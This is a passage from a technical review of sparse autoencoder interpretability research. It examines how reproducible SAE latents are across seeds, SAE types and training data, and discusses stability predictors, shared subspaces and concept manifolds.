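| Gated | 0.737 | 0.703 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.627 | 0.584 |
| JumpReLU | 0.495 | 0.741 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.474 | 0.572 |

One possible explanation is that ReLU SAEs buy their stability with worse reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a clear trade-off, and at similar L0 it is:

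| SAE on GPT-2, layer 7 | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

But the difference remains when we compare SAEs with nearly the same explained variance. The ReLU SAE at an L0 of 91 explains about as much variance as the TopK SAE at 32, and 76.4% of its latents are stable, compared with 61.9% for the TopK SAE. The JumpReLU SAE at 93 explains exactly as much as the TopK SAE at 80 and has about a third as many unstable latents. ReLU SAEs do reconstruct less well, but that does not fully account for their stability.

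It also cannot explain why these results differ from those of Song and colleagues, and neither can the choice of measure. In the ReLU SAE at an L0 of 62, 81% of latents have a match at a cosine of at least 0.7 in at least 95% of runs. Those latents alone bring the average best cosine to at least 0.54, above the 0.474 that Song and colleagues report for Pythia-160M. One-to-one matching could lower this figure, but in the GPT-2 TopK dictionaries it gave almost the same matches as nearest neighbours. The two groups' ReLU SAEs must therefore differ in how repeatable they are, not just in how the researchers measured it.

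Rarely active latents probably explain part of this difference. PW-MCC averages over every latent, including dead ones, which never activate and may stay close to their random starting directions. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAEs have more dead and rarely active latents than their TopK SAEs, and that these latents add little to the score. Dead latents may not be the only cause, though, because if working latents matched at 0.8 and dead ones at 0.1, nearly half of the dictionary would have to be dead to bring the average down to 0.474.

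Dead latents evidently did not cause this problem for Gerasimov and colleagues. A dead latent pointing in a random direction would have no match in other runs and so would count as unstable, but only 0.3% of the latents in their sparser ReLU SAE were unstable. They added a loss term that trains inactive latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones missed, which tends to bring the inactive latents back into use.

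Studies also differ in which latents they count. In one of Jedryszek and Crook's recipes, the strictly shared fraction nearly doubled when they left out latents whose encoder and decoder vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.1 or less. A method that leaves many latents unused will therefore look much less stable across seeds in a study that counts them all.

For each type of SAE, Song and colleagues tried several sparsity levels and reported the one with the highest PW-MCC, which favours every type to some degree. On Pythia-160M, TopK scored best at the sparsest setting they tried, *k* = 20, and ReLU scored best at the strongest penalty they tried, 0.06, so either type might have scored higher beyond the range tested.

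The range of ReLU penalties may have been too narrow for a fair comparison. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues used the same penalties on Gemma 2 2B in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). At the weakest penalty, their ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents had about 1,300 active on each token, compared with 62 and 91 in the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues. If the Pythia SAEs were also dense, Song and colleagues compared very sparse TopK SAEs with much less sparse ReLU ones. This explains Song and colleagues' Gemma results less easily, because the best ReLU penalty there was 0.03, in the middle of the range.

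Their artificial data also give TopK an advantage, because each input contained exactly three features and the TopK SAEs kept exactly three latents. In real activations, the number of features presumably varies between tokens, so a method that fixes this number loses some of its advantage.

The two findings for ReLU come from different tests and training code, though both were on GPT-2. Ghosh and colleagues found the same ordering on Gemma when they compared SAEs trained on 50 million and 500 million tokens, with 47% of latents shared for ReLU and 29% for BatchTopK. The ranking by Song and colleagues also varies by model, with JumpReLU fifth of these six types on Pythia-160M but second on Gemma. The better-supported conclusion is that an L1 penalty makes dictionaries more repeatable if most latents stay in use, but makes reconstruction somewhat worse.

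### Reconstruction settles before the dictionary does

An SAE can reach its final reconstruction quality long before its latents become repeatable across seeds. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (also circulated as *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*) shows that reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions between seeds is still within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. The SAEs in this study were trained with limited compute on a stored set of activations.

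Without that baseline, the score could look like partial agreement. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but agreement on when latents are active and what they do rose more slowly. The study also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent, which matters for uncertainty estimates because each of the nine runs appears in eight of the 36 pairs.

Ghosh and colleagues examined how much data an SAE needs. They trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 and 50 million activations, and compared each with a reference SAE of the same type trained on 500 million, using the strict test for shared latents and the SAEBench scores.

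On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was close to the reference at the smallest budget, but the latents were not:

| SAE type | Activations | Encoder and decoder choose the same partner | Shared at a cosine of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
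| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |

The gap between the two right-hand columns shows that many latents have a recognisable partner that does not point in nearly the same direction. In the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations, the average cosine between matched decoder directions was 0.454. One latent for medical topics such as cancer was matched with a latent for mathematical expressions and code, at an average similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. In a pair with similarity above 0.8, both latents responded to comparative adjectives, often followed by "than".

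Most of the benchmark scores were close to the reference from the start or moved up and down without a clear trend. In a ReLU SAE with 16,384 latents, the reconstruction preserved 0.993 of the language model's performance with 5 million activations and 0.995 with 500 million. The score for written descriptions of latents rose from 0.703 to 0.712. Accuracy in finding a concept with a single latent rose more, from 0.756 to 0.805.

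Such scores can settle early for reasons that have little to do with the dictionary's quality. With around 1,300 latents active on each token, that SAE can reconstruct most activations even if individual latents are poorly chosen. Ghosh and colleagues also found targeted probe perturbation "remarkably insensitive" to the number of activations, but this may come from the test itself, since it did poorly in Chanin's audit.

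Given these results, researchers cannot infer from good reconstruction and benchmark scores that another run would find the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility directly whenever a researcher intends to study individual latents.

### Changing the data instead of the seed

The main seed studies keep the training data fixed, whereas Ghosh and colleagues changed the amount of data, apparently without changing the seed. They list the positions of three matched pairs of latents from their Gemma ReLU SAEs. In two of the pairs, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries (2782 for one pair and 1507 for the other). With thousands of latents, independent starting weights would almost never put matching latents in the same positions.

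A shared start would also help explain why so many encoder and decoder matchings agree at low cosines. If a latent's encoder and decoder vectors both stay partly aligned with the same starting direction, both matchings will tend to pair it with the latent that started from that direction. The strict shares in the table are therefore probably higher than they would be with different seeds.

Even with this help, training on less data changed the dictionary more than changing the seed did. For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Song and colleagues found an average matched cosine of 0.74 between two seeds, each trained on 500 million tokens. Ghosh and colleagues found 0.454 between an SAE trained on 5 million tokens and one trained on 500 million. The comparison is rough because the studies used different text collections and may have used different widths, but the difference is large.

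The result may reflect training length as much as the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues say they kept the number of training steps fixed, but also that they used each selected activation only once. At 2,048 activations per step, 5 million activations last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000. If the runs with less data were shorter, their latents had less time to move from their starting points. Training repeatedly on the same 5 million activations for the full number of steps would separate the two effects.

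The choice of training activations also matters, even when their number is the same. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that repeatedly picks the activation farthest from those already chosen. With 5 million Gemma activations, this method selected vectors that were on average 29% longer than those in the full set. The resulting SAEs reconstructed activations less well, but written descriptions of their latents scored better in 79% of comparisons. Unlike a new seed, new data can change which solutions are best.

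Ghosh and colleagues also prove when the amount of data should stop mattering. An SAE trained on a random fraction of the data and one trained on all of it will converge to the same dictionary if four conditions hold:

1. Both runs have the same training objective.
2. The average loss on each sample approaches the loss on the whole distribution as the sample grows.
3. Training comes close to the best possible solution.
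4. All the best solutions contain the same latents, apart from their order.

Two runs that approach the same dictionary must also approach each other. This argument depends mostly on training getting close to the best dictionary and on there being only one best dictionary, and the GPT-2 results suggest that at least one of these conditions fails in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same objective and the same 10 billion tokens for every run, yet about 8% of the latents recurred in almost none of the other runs. Differences in data can't explain this, so either training stops at different imperfect solutions, or several different dictionaries are equally good.

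## Which latents recur, and how much they matter

The latents that disappear when the seed changes tend to be active less often and less strongly than the others, and their written descriptions mention spelling more often than meaning. They also contribute less to the reconstruction, although some respond to clear patterns that another run misses.

### Activation frequency

Song and colleagues matched the latents of two TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M and grouped the pairs by how often they are active:

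| Activations per million tokens | Mean cosine | Share of all pairs | Standard deviation of the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 0.514 | 0.8% | 0.280 |
| 2.4–54.1 | 0.742 | 15.6% | 0.295 |
| 54.1–1,200 | 0.837 | 61.6% | 0.209 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 0.888 | 21.8% | 0.157 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 0.964 | 0.2% | 0.087 |

Mean agreement rises with each step up in frequency. These SAEs trained on 500 million tokens, so a latent in the rarest group was active only about 50 to 1,200 times during training. But that group makes up less than 1% of the dictionary. About 60% of the total shortfall from perfect agreement comes from the middle group, which has by far the most latents. The standard deviations are also large, so frequency poorly predicts whether any one latent will recur.

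Song and colleagues explain the trend with artificial data in which some concepts are much more common than others, as in natural language. They divided 800 features into ten groups of 80, made the *i*-th group appear with a probability proportional to 1/*i*, and trained an SAE with only 80 latents. The number of latents a group received grew roughly as its probability to the power 1.34, so common groups received more than a proportional share. By this formula, the most common group, with 34% of the inputs, gets about 36 latents, and the rarest, with 3.4%, gets one or two. One or two latents can cover 80 features in many ways that are about equally good, so the latents a run learns for the rarest group depend heavily on the seed.

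Paulo and Belrose found a less regular relation when they compared how often each latent in one SAE was active over 10 million tokens with how many of eight other runs contained a counterpart. The most frequent latents had counterparts in all eight runs, and the rarest had none. But a significant number of unmatched latents were active more often than latents found in every run, and over part of the range, frequency fell as similarity rose.

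Training length may explain part of the difference. Paulo and Belrose trained on 8 billion tokens, so a latent active once per million tokens had about 8,000 activations to learn from, compared with 500 in Song and colleagues' study. The definition of frequency may matter too. In their plots, Song and colleagues use the lower of the two frequencies in a matched pair, while Paulo and Belrose took the frequency from one SAE only. The latents in a poor match are largely unrelated, and the lower of two unrelated frequencies is usually well below average. Using the lower frequency therefore shifts poor matches towards low frequencies, and if Song and colleagues' table uses the same definition, it overstates the trend.

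In the 96 GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, unstable latents are active on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents. There are also far fewer unstable latents, so only about 3 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are unstable, while 32 to 38 are stable. The rest recur in only some runs.

### Word fragments and phrases

Gerasimov and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate each latent. If $\pi_i(v)$ is the share of latent $i$'s activations that fall on token $v$, its token entropy is

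$$H_i = -\sum_v \pi_i(v)\ln \pi_i(v)$$

Entropy measures token diversity. It is 0 for a latent that responds to a single token and 2.3 for one that responds equally often to ten tokens. Unstable latents have lower token diversity on average, but both groups contain specific and broad latents. Unstable latents range from punctuation and formatting to short word fragments, and stable ones range from single words or close synonyms to concepts that many different words can express.

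The written descriptions differ in the same way. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model, Qwen3-32B, describe each latent and then counted certain words in the descriptions:

| Word in the description | Latents found in under 5% of runs | Found in 5–10% | Found in at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 8.2% | 5.2% |
| "letter" | 10.8% | 6.8% | 3.7% |
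| "phrase" | 4.1% | 20.5% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 3.2% | 6.0% |

A typical unstable latent responds to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The middle column contains only 220 latents, but its descriptions are much closer to those of the stable group. The emphasis on spelling is therefore strongest in latents that recur in almost no other run and much weaker in those that recur occasionally.

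Stability can usually be predicted from the descriptions alone. The researchers gave 100 descriptions labelled 0 or 1 to GPT-5, without saying what the labels meant, and asked it to label 100 more. It got 88% right, compared with 50% for guessing.

Some of the unstable latents may not have a coherent description. One is described as responding to "partial words with double letters in the middle", but its examples include "Phys", "iodin" and "Coleman", which have no double letters. This description still passed the researchers' quality cutoff, a detection score of 0.7. The detection score is the accuracy of a language model that uses the description to judge whether a passage activates the latent. The cutoff is lenient, because 12 of the 14 test passages for each latent appear to have been chosen because they activate it, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 0.86. A perfect score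 is a stricter test, and the share of stable latents that reach it is about 4.5 times the share of unstable ones.

### Removing stable and unstable latents

To measure how much stable and unstable latents contribute, Gerasimov and colleagues set the activations of either *N* random stable latents or 4*N* random unstable ones to zero, leaving the others unchanged. They repeated this with ten random draws for each value of *N*. They measured the explained variance of the remaining reconstruction, then substituted it for GPT-2's activations and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token. Removing latents also changes the length of the reconstruction, so they repeated the tests after rescaling it to its original length.

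Unstable latents activate less often, but at the average rates, 4*N* of them have about 1.6 times as many activations as *N* stable ones. Even so, removing the unstable latents barely changed the explained variance and worsened the predictions only modestly, while removing far fewer stable latents did much more damage.

Unstable latents therefore matter less both because they activate rarely and because their individual activations contribute less, probably since many of these are weak. If the reconstruction is good, removing a latent with activation $z$ raises the squared error by about $z^2$, so halving the activation reduces this increase to about a quarter. The experiment approximately matched stable and unstable latents by the number of activations but not by their strength, and stable latents have more of the very large activations.

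The result covers typical latents on typical text, so it is weak evidence about rare concepts. Suppose one latent is active on one token in 100,000, and removing it raises the prediction loss on those tokens by 2, which makes the correct next token about seven times less likely. Another is active on one token in 100, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by 0.01. Averaged over all tokens, the loss rises by 0.00002 for the rare latent and by 0.0001 for the common one. The common latent therefore appears five times as important, although the model depends much more on the rare one where it is active. An average over a random group of latents can also hide a few important ones among hundreds of unimportant ones.

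This matters for the safety argument, which is about behaviour that is rare in ordinary text. Song and colleagues similarly warn that preferring consistent latents could lead researchers to overlook rare patterns, such as those for minority groups or low-resource languages. Measuring the loss only on the tokens where each latent is active would better test its importance for a rare concept.

There is also weak evidence that less stable directions help reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from latents that recur in many runs and trained it briefly, some of the latents moved to directions with a lower reappearance probability. They take this as a sign that such directions are useful. But the latents were chosen for their high probabilities, so almost any movement would tend to lower those probabilities.

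### Interpretable latents that another run misses

Paulo and Belrose described every latent in two SAEs with 32,768 latents and tested each description on 100 passages that activate the latent and 100 that do not. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for always giving the same answer. A quarter of the latents scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.80. Latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well.

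One such latent responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its best match in the other SAE has a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and responds to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. The match's description scored 0.56. The description of another latent, which responds to articles and other common words in formal legal text, scored 0.91, while that of its match, which responds to punctuation and short connecting words, scored 0.46.

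Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs for the contrast between a good description in one SAE and a poor one in the other, so the examples show that clear patterns can be missing from a run but not how often this happens. The other SAE may still preserve the information, because several of its latents might together reconstruct the same activations even if none of them corresponds to country names in citations. But a researcher who searched that dictionary for such a latent might well not find one.

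### An untrained network as a control

A good description shows that a latent follows a pattern, but the model may not have learned that pattern. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. For one set of copies, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original. They then had a language model describe 100 latents from each SAE and test the descriptions.

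In many settings, the scores were similar for the trained and random networks. The gap was wider for the smaller models, consistent with Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance.

The likely explanation is that a random network still produces similar activations each time it receives the same token, so an SAE can learn latents for individual tokens, which are easy to describe. The random networks' latents responded to fewer different tokens than the trained models' latents, and they did not become broader in later layers as the trained models' latents did.

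Reconstruction quality can be just as uninformative. Li trained SAEs on random vectors with the same covariance as the activations of the vision model SigLIP. These SAEs left 10.6% of the variance unexplained, compared with 9.6% for SAEs trained on the real activations.

Recurrence distinguishes a trained network from a random one. Few latents recurred in the SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, although the latents' descriptions scored well. Token latents did not recur, which is surprising because every run received the same tokens. One possible reason is that each run grouped the tokens differently, since GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and the dictionary has only 16,384 latents. The mixtures of unrelated word fragments among the trained model's unstable latents could have the same cause, but nobody has tested this.

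The two GPT-2 models have the same architecture, but only one was trained. The control is therefore good evidence that most stable latents depend on something GPT-2 learned, not only on the text and the SAE training. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that stable latents are much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match in a dictionary for the next layer, so their directions tend to persist through the model.

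A latent can recur even if the model does not use its direction in computation, because SAEs with too low an L0 may learn the same mixed latents. Latents that fail to recur are not necessarily artefacts, since different runs may describe the same learned structure with different latents.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training many SAEs to find out which latents recur takes a lot of compute. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether recurrence can be predicted from a single run. The study fitted a logistic regression on six statistics from one TopK SAE for Pythia-70M to separate stable latents from those with no match in either of the other two runs.

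The study scores the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random stable latent above a random unstable one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The six statistics together reached 0.869 at $k=64$, compared with 0.610 for activation frequency alone:

| Statistic | AUROC alone | Loss when removed from the six |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour crowding: mean cosine with the ten nearest latents in the same dictionary | 0.816 | 0.032 |
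| Reconstruction contribution: rise in error when the latent is zeroed, on tokens where it is active | 0.802 | 0.002 |
| Mean activation when active | 0.780 | 0.037 |
| Length of the encoder vector | 0.614 | 0.009 |
| Activation frequency | 0.610 | 0.000 |
| Encoder bias | 0.545 | 0.004 |

Reconstruction contribution is a strong predictor alone but adds almost nothing to the other predictors, presumably because it is roughly the square of the activation and so repeats the information in the mean activation. Frequency may do poorly because the study left out latents with fewer than 100 activations in 1.31 million tokens, or about 76 per million. That cutoff would exclude the two rarest groups in the table from Song and colleagues, where agreement was lowest.

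The classifier also had an easier task than a researcher would face in practice, because the study excluded the latents that are hardest to classify, those with a match in one of the other runs but not in both. However, adding runs did not weaken the result. Neighbour crowding alone reached 0.857 with five seeds, compared with 0.812 with only three of them.

Crowded latents recurred more often than isolated ones, contrary to the study's prediction. The reasoning behind that prediction was that every run would probably find an isolated direction, while a crowded region would leave more freedom to choose directions. The study suggests that crowded regions may contain important concepts to which every run devotes many latents, while isolated latents may be accidents of the starting weights.

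Chance matches in crowded regions do not seem to explain this. When the study rotated the partner dictionary at random and labelled the latents with the best remaining matches as stable, crowding predicted these labels no better than chance (0.501). When it counted only matches whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.5, the classifier's score was essentially unchanged at 0.872.

Feature splitting could still account for some of the effect. In the base64 example, the letter and digit latents each have a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the general latent. If one run learns the two specific latents and another learns only the general one, both specific latents are crowded and count as matched. If letters make up half of the base64 tokens, the letter latent's correlation with the general one is about 0.7, so the pair would pass the activation test too. Such pairs are probably a minority,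 because the median correlation in the most crowded tenth of latents is 0.95.

A classifier fitted to one SAE works almost as well on an SAE trained with another seed, with its score dropping by at most 0.0013. It also transfers to larger models of the same family. A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M scored 0.848 on Pythia-160M and 0.819 on Pythia-410M, compared with 0.852 and 0.831 for classifiers fitted on those models' own labels.

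The classifier expresses each statistic as a number of standard deviations from the mean, and to transfer to GPT-2 small it needs GPT-2's means and standard deviations instead of Pythia-70M's. Reconstruction contribution varies 142 times as much in GPT-2 as in Pythia-70M, so with Pythia's values this statistic dominated the result and the score fell to 0.414, which is worse than chance. With GPT-2's values, the score was 0.772, compared with 0.823 for a classifier fitted on GPT-2 labels. This adjustment does not require training more seeds, because it uses only the statistics of the one SAE.

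The classifier transfers less well between training lengths. Fitted after 50 million tokens and applied after a billion, it scored only 0.697. The share of labeled latents that were stable had risen from 15% to 76% in between, so the classifier had learned from a very different population.

Such a predictor would be most useful for collections with a single seed, such as Gemma Scope. But Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU SAEs, and the study tested only TopK SAEs at one layer of each model. A high score would predict only that another run has a latent with a similar direction, and in Li's vision models, many pairs with similar directions had clearly different effects on the output.

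## Unstable latents that span a stable subspace

A latent can lack a counterpart in another run even when the latents of both runs span the same subspace. Suppose one component of the activation vector can point in any direction within a plane, and two runs each cover the plane with three latents. Run A places them at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and run B at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest latents in the two runs are 60 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is 0.5 and none of them match at the usual cutoff of 0.7.

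Yet either set can reconstruct every vector in the plane from at most two active latents. A vector of length 1 at 30 degrees needs activations of 1.15 and 0.58 in both dictionaries. If all directions are equally common, the two dictionaries have the same average squared error, L0 and L1, so their loss is equal and the starting weights can determine which one a run learns. If the vectors instead clustered at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, run A would need one active latent where run B needs two, so A would have a lower sparsity penalty. This kind of seed dependence therefore requires a shared subspace and data that do not cluster around particular directions within it.

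### Effective rank

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this pattern in their 96 GPT-2 dictionaries. They put the decoder directions of a set of latents side by side in a matrix $X$ and computed its singular value decomposition. This gives a list of perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the latents' combined squared length lies along each. The amount along direction $k$ is the square of the singular value $\sigma_k$. The effective rank is

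$$\text{ER}(X) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Run A's three latents have two nonzero singular values, which are equal, so their effective rank is 2, the dimension of the plane. If the singular values were 3 and 1, the effective rank would be 1.75, because most of the latents would lie close to a single line.

A small set of latents cannot span as many dimensions as a large one, and there are far fewer unstable latents than stable ones. The researchers therefore compared random samples of equal size:

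| Share of other runs in which the latent recurs | Effective rank divided by 768 | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1% | 0.587 | 451 |
| At most 5% | 0.649 | 498 |
| At least 95% | 0.808 | 621 |
| At least 99% | 0.804 | 617 |

A sample of 768 random directions in 768 dimensions has a ratio of about 0.8 rather than 1, because some singular values are small by chance. The informative result is that unstable latents occupy 20% to 27% fewer effective dimensions than stable ones.

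That still leaves 450 to 500 dimensions, so "low-rank" is relative. The large number of dimensions helps explain why individual latents fail to recur. Two random directions have a cosine of at least 0.7 about 25% of the time in a plane, 15% of the time in three dimensions and 1% of the time in nine. In hundreds of dimensions, two runs could cover the same subspace without any of their latents matching.

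### One seed's subspace applied to another

To test whether the subspace recurs, Gerasimov and colleagues took the top $r$ singular directions of the unstable latents in one seed, $a$, and projected the unstable latents of another seed, $s$, onto them. With $P^{(a)}(r)$ for the projection, the measure is

$$\text{EV}^{(a \to s)}(r) = \frac{\lVert P^{(a)}(r)\, X^{(s)}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{(s)}\rVert_F^2}$$

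where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of all squared entries. Decoder directions have length one, so this is the average share of each latent's squared length that lies inside the other seed's subspace. For runs A and B in the plane, it is 1 at $r = 2$, although no latent has a match. An unrelated subspace would capture $r/d$ on average, or 13% for 100 of 768 dimensions.

On average across pairs of seeds, the top directions from one run accounted for nearly as much of a second run's latents as the second run's own top directions did, for both stable and unstable latents.

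Any two sets of latents might share their leading directions simply because all the runs reconstruct the same activations, which would explain the result. A further experiment makes this less likely to be the whole explanation. The researchers trained a logistic regression to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. Its F1 score levelled off at about 0.73 for latents that recur in no other run and 0.67 for those that recur in at most 10%, compared with about 0.2 for labelling every latent unstable. The classifier did almost as well on a dictionary from a different seed, so the unstable latents tend to lie in a distinct region that is similar across runs.

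Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that these regions may come from the attention layers, since other studies have found that attention outputs concentrate in relatively few dimensions. Ghosh and colleagues think the result reconciles the disagreement between seeds with Lan and colleagues' finding that SAE latents span similar spaces even across language models.

### Twenty features in a plane

The true features of GPT-2 are unknown, so Gerasimov and colleagues used synthetic data to test whether a shared subspace is enough to cause instability. They generated 100 feature directions in 32 dimensions. Eighty were ordinary directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each input was the sum of eight features, each with strength 1. They then trained TopK SAEs on these inputs with several seeds.

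The latents for the 80 ordinary features recurred in almost every run and closely matched the true directions. Those for the 20 confined features recurred only about a quarter of the time and matched the true directions much less closely. The same difference appeared when the researchers varied the dimension of the shared subspace and the number of active features.

Inputs contain 1.6 of the confined features on average. When two occur together, the SAE receives only their sum, another vector in the plane that many other pairs of directions could reconstruct. An ordinary feature does not share a plane with 19 others, so the SAE has much less freedom in how to represent it.

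The low recurrence rate suggests that the SAEs differed in more than the axes they learned for the plane. If each run had placed even ten latents at random directions within the plane, a given latent would have a match in another run about 95% of the time. The actual rate was 25%, so many of the learned latents must have had substantial components outside the plane, probably from ordinary features. The subspace measurements are consistent with this, since the similarity between seeds was clearly above the random baseline but not perfect.

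The confined features were nevertheless recoverable from the data. Suppose an input contains one of them, and the SAE reconstructs the ordinary features correctly and activates one unstable latent. With $h$ for the input, $\hat h$ for the reconstruction and $\hat g$ for the unstable latent's contribution, the true confined feature is approximately

$$g \approx h - \hat h + \hat g$$

Gerasimov and colleagues computed this vector for every input with exactly one active unstable latent, grouped the results into 20 clusters and replaced the unstable decoder directions with the cluster centres, which matched the true features much better. So a region can contain definite features even when its latents are unstable. The method is not a way to repair an SAE trained on a language model, though, because it requires knowing the number of confined features in advance, and retraining the encoder around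 the corrected directions did not improve reconstruction.

### Concepts that form curves and surfaces

In the artificial data, the plane contained 20 separate features. A region could instead contain one concept that varies continuously, such as temperature, with no separate directions to find. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) develop this account in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, where a manifold is a curve or surface on which a concept's activations lie. In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the days of the week form a circle, temperatures form a line, years form a helix and colours form a curved surface.

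They also tested whether the model's output depends on these shapes by shifting an activation in small steps from the average position for one value to the average for the next, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the possible answers changed smoothly.

An SAE can represent such a shape in three ways. In "capture", a small group of latents spans the subspace that contains the shape, and the same latents are active along the whole shape. In "shattering", each latent covers its own part of the shape. In "dilution", many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

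Bhalla and colleagues found mostly dilution. They trained five types of SAE on the Llama activations and reconstructed each shape from a growing number of latents. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies. For years, most of the SAEs had latents for the final digit, which were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. For days of the week, individual latents responded to particular days.

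On this account, two dictionaries are expected to disagree, because the same shape has many equally good tilings. Bhalla and colleagues compared different types of SAE but did not train SAEs that differ only in the seed. Across types, decoder directions aligned weakly, while the latents' activations on points along a given shape aligned strongly. This is only modest support for the account because, as they point out, any SAE that reconstructs the activations well must preserve the positions of points along the shape.

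It also suggests comparing groups of latents instead of individual ones. A statistical model of which latents are active together, and which exclude each other, identified the latents belonging to the same shape much better than decoder similarity did. The model recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and found one the researchers had not looked for, which tracks uncertainty in scientific measurements.

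### Predictions for width and seed

If SAEs tile continuous concepts, a wider dictionary can keep splitting them into finer pieces, and no width is the right one. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports a test in which ReLU SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents reconstructed points on a circle. The loss fell slightly as the tiles became finer and levelled off only after dozens of latents.

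Those extra tiles could take the place of latents for rare features. Michaud and colleagues model this by assuming that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents is proportional to $n^{-\beta}$. A small $\beta$ means that each extra tile still helps a little, even when there are already many. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width $N$. If it is smaller, common features absorb most of the new latents, and the number found grows only as

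$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as wide finds about five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

It is unclear whether real SAEs behave like this. Michaud and colleagues measured $\beta$ at about 0.05 on artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions. They estimated $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from two Gemma Scope dictionaries in which activation frequency falls with rank as a power law, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. But in their formula that exponent equals $1 + \alpha$, so the measurements would make $\alpha$ negative, which is the harmless case. Latent frequencies are also a poor guide to feature frequencies, because splitting and tiling change them.

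Tiling may also depend on the unrealistic assumption that every point lies at the same distance from the centre. A feature's strength usually varies, and when Michaud and colleagues varied the distance between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They consider this probably the strongest argument that continuous features do not cause a problem for wide SAEs. The Gemma Scope dictionaries they examined also had few latents with extremely close neighbours, whereas fine tiling of a simple shape would produce many. In one dictionary, the nearest neighbours of those few latents had all stopped activating.

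Runs with different seeds can place their tiles at different points, but finer tiles make this harder to detect by cosine. With eight evenly spaced latents on a circle, every direction is within 22.5 degrees of one of them, so any other run's latents on that circle would match at 0.92 or higher. In the axis solution, two sets of axes in a plane always match at 0.71 or higher, just above the cutoff of 0.7, but in three dimensions the best match can be as low as 0.58. Simple circles therefore cannot account for many of the latents that disappear at this cutoff. Explaining them requires shapes that occupy more dimensions, or latents that mix several concepts.

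### Limits of the geometric explanation

If latents in crowded regions matched across seeds only because each had some neighbour above the cutoff, the matches would be close in direction but respond to partly different inputs. For example, if two runs divided a circle into equal arcs starting at random points, a typical latent would share about three quarters of its tokens with its best match and a quarter with its second best. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, however, activation correlations were high for the best match and close to zero for the second best, which fits this poorly. The runs evidently agree on particular latents in crowded regions, not just on the region. But the correlations covered only latents that recur, so the unstable ones could still be different axes for a shared subspace.

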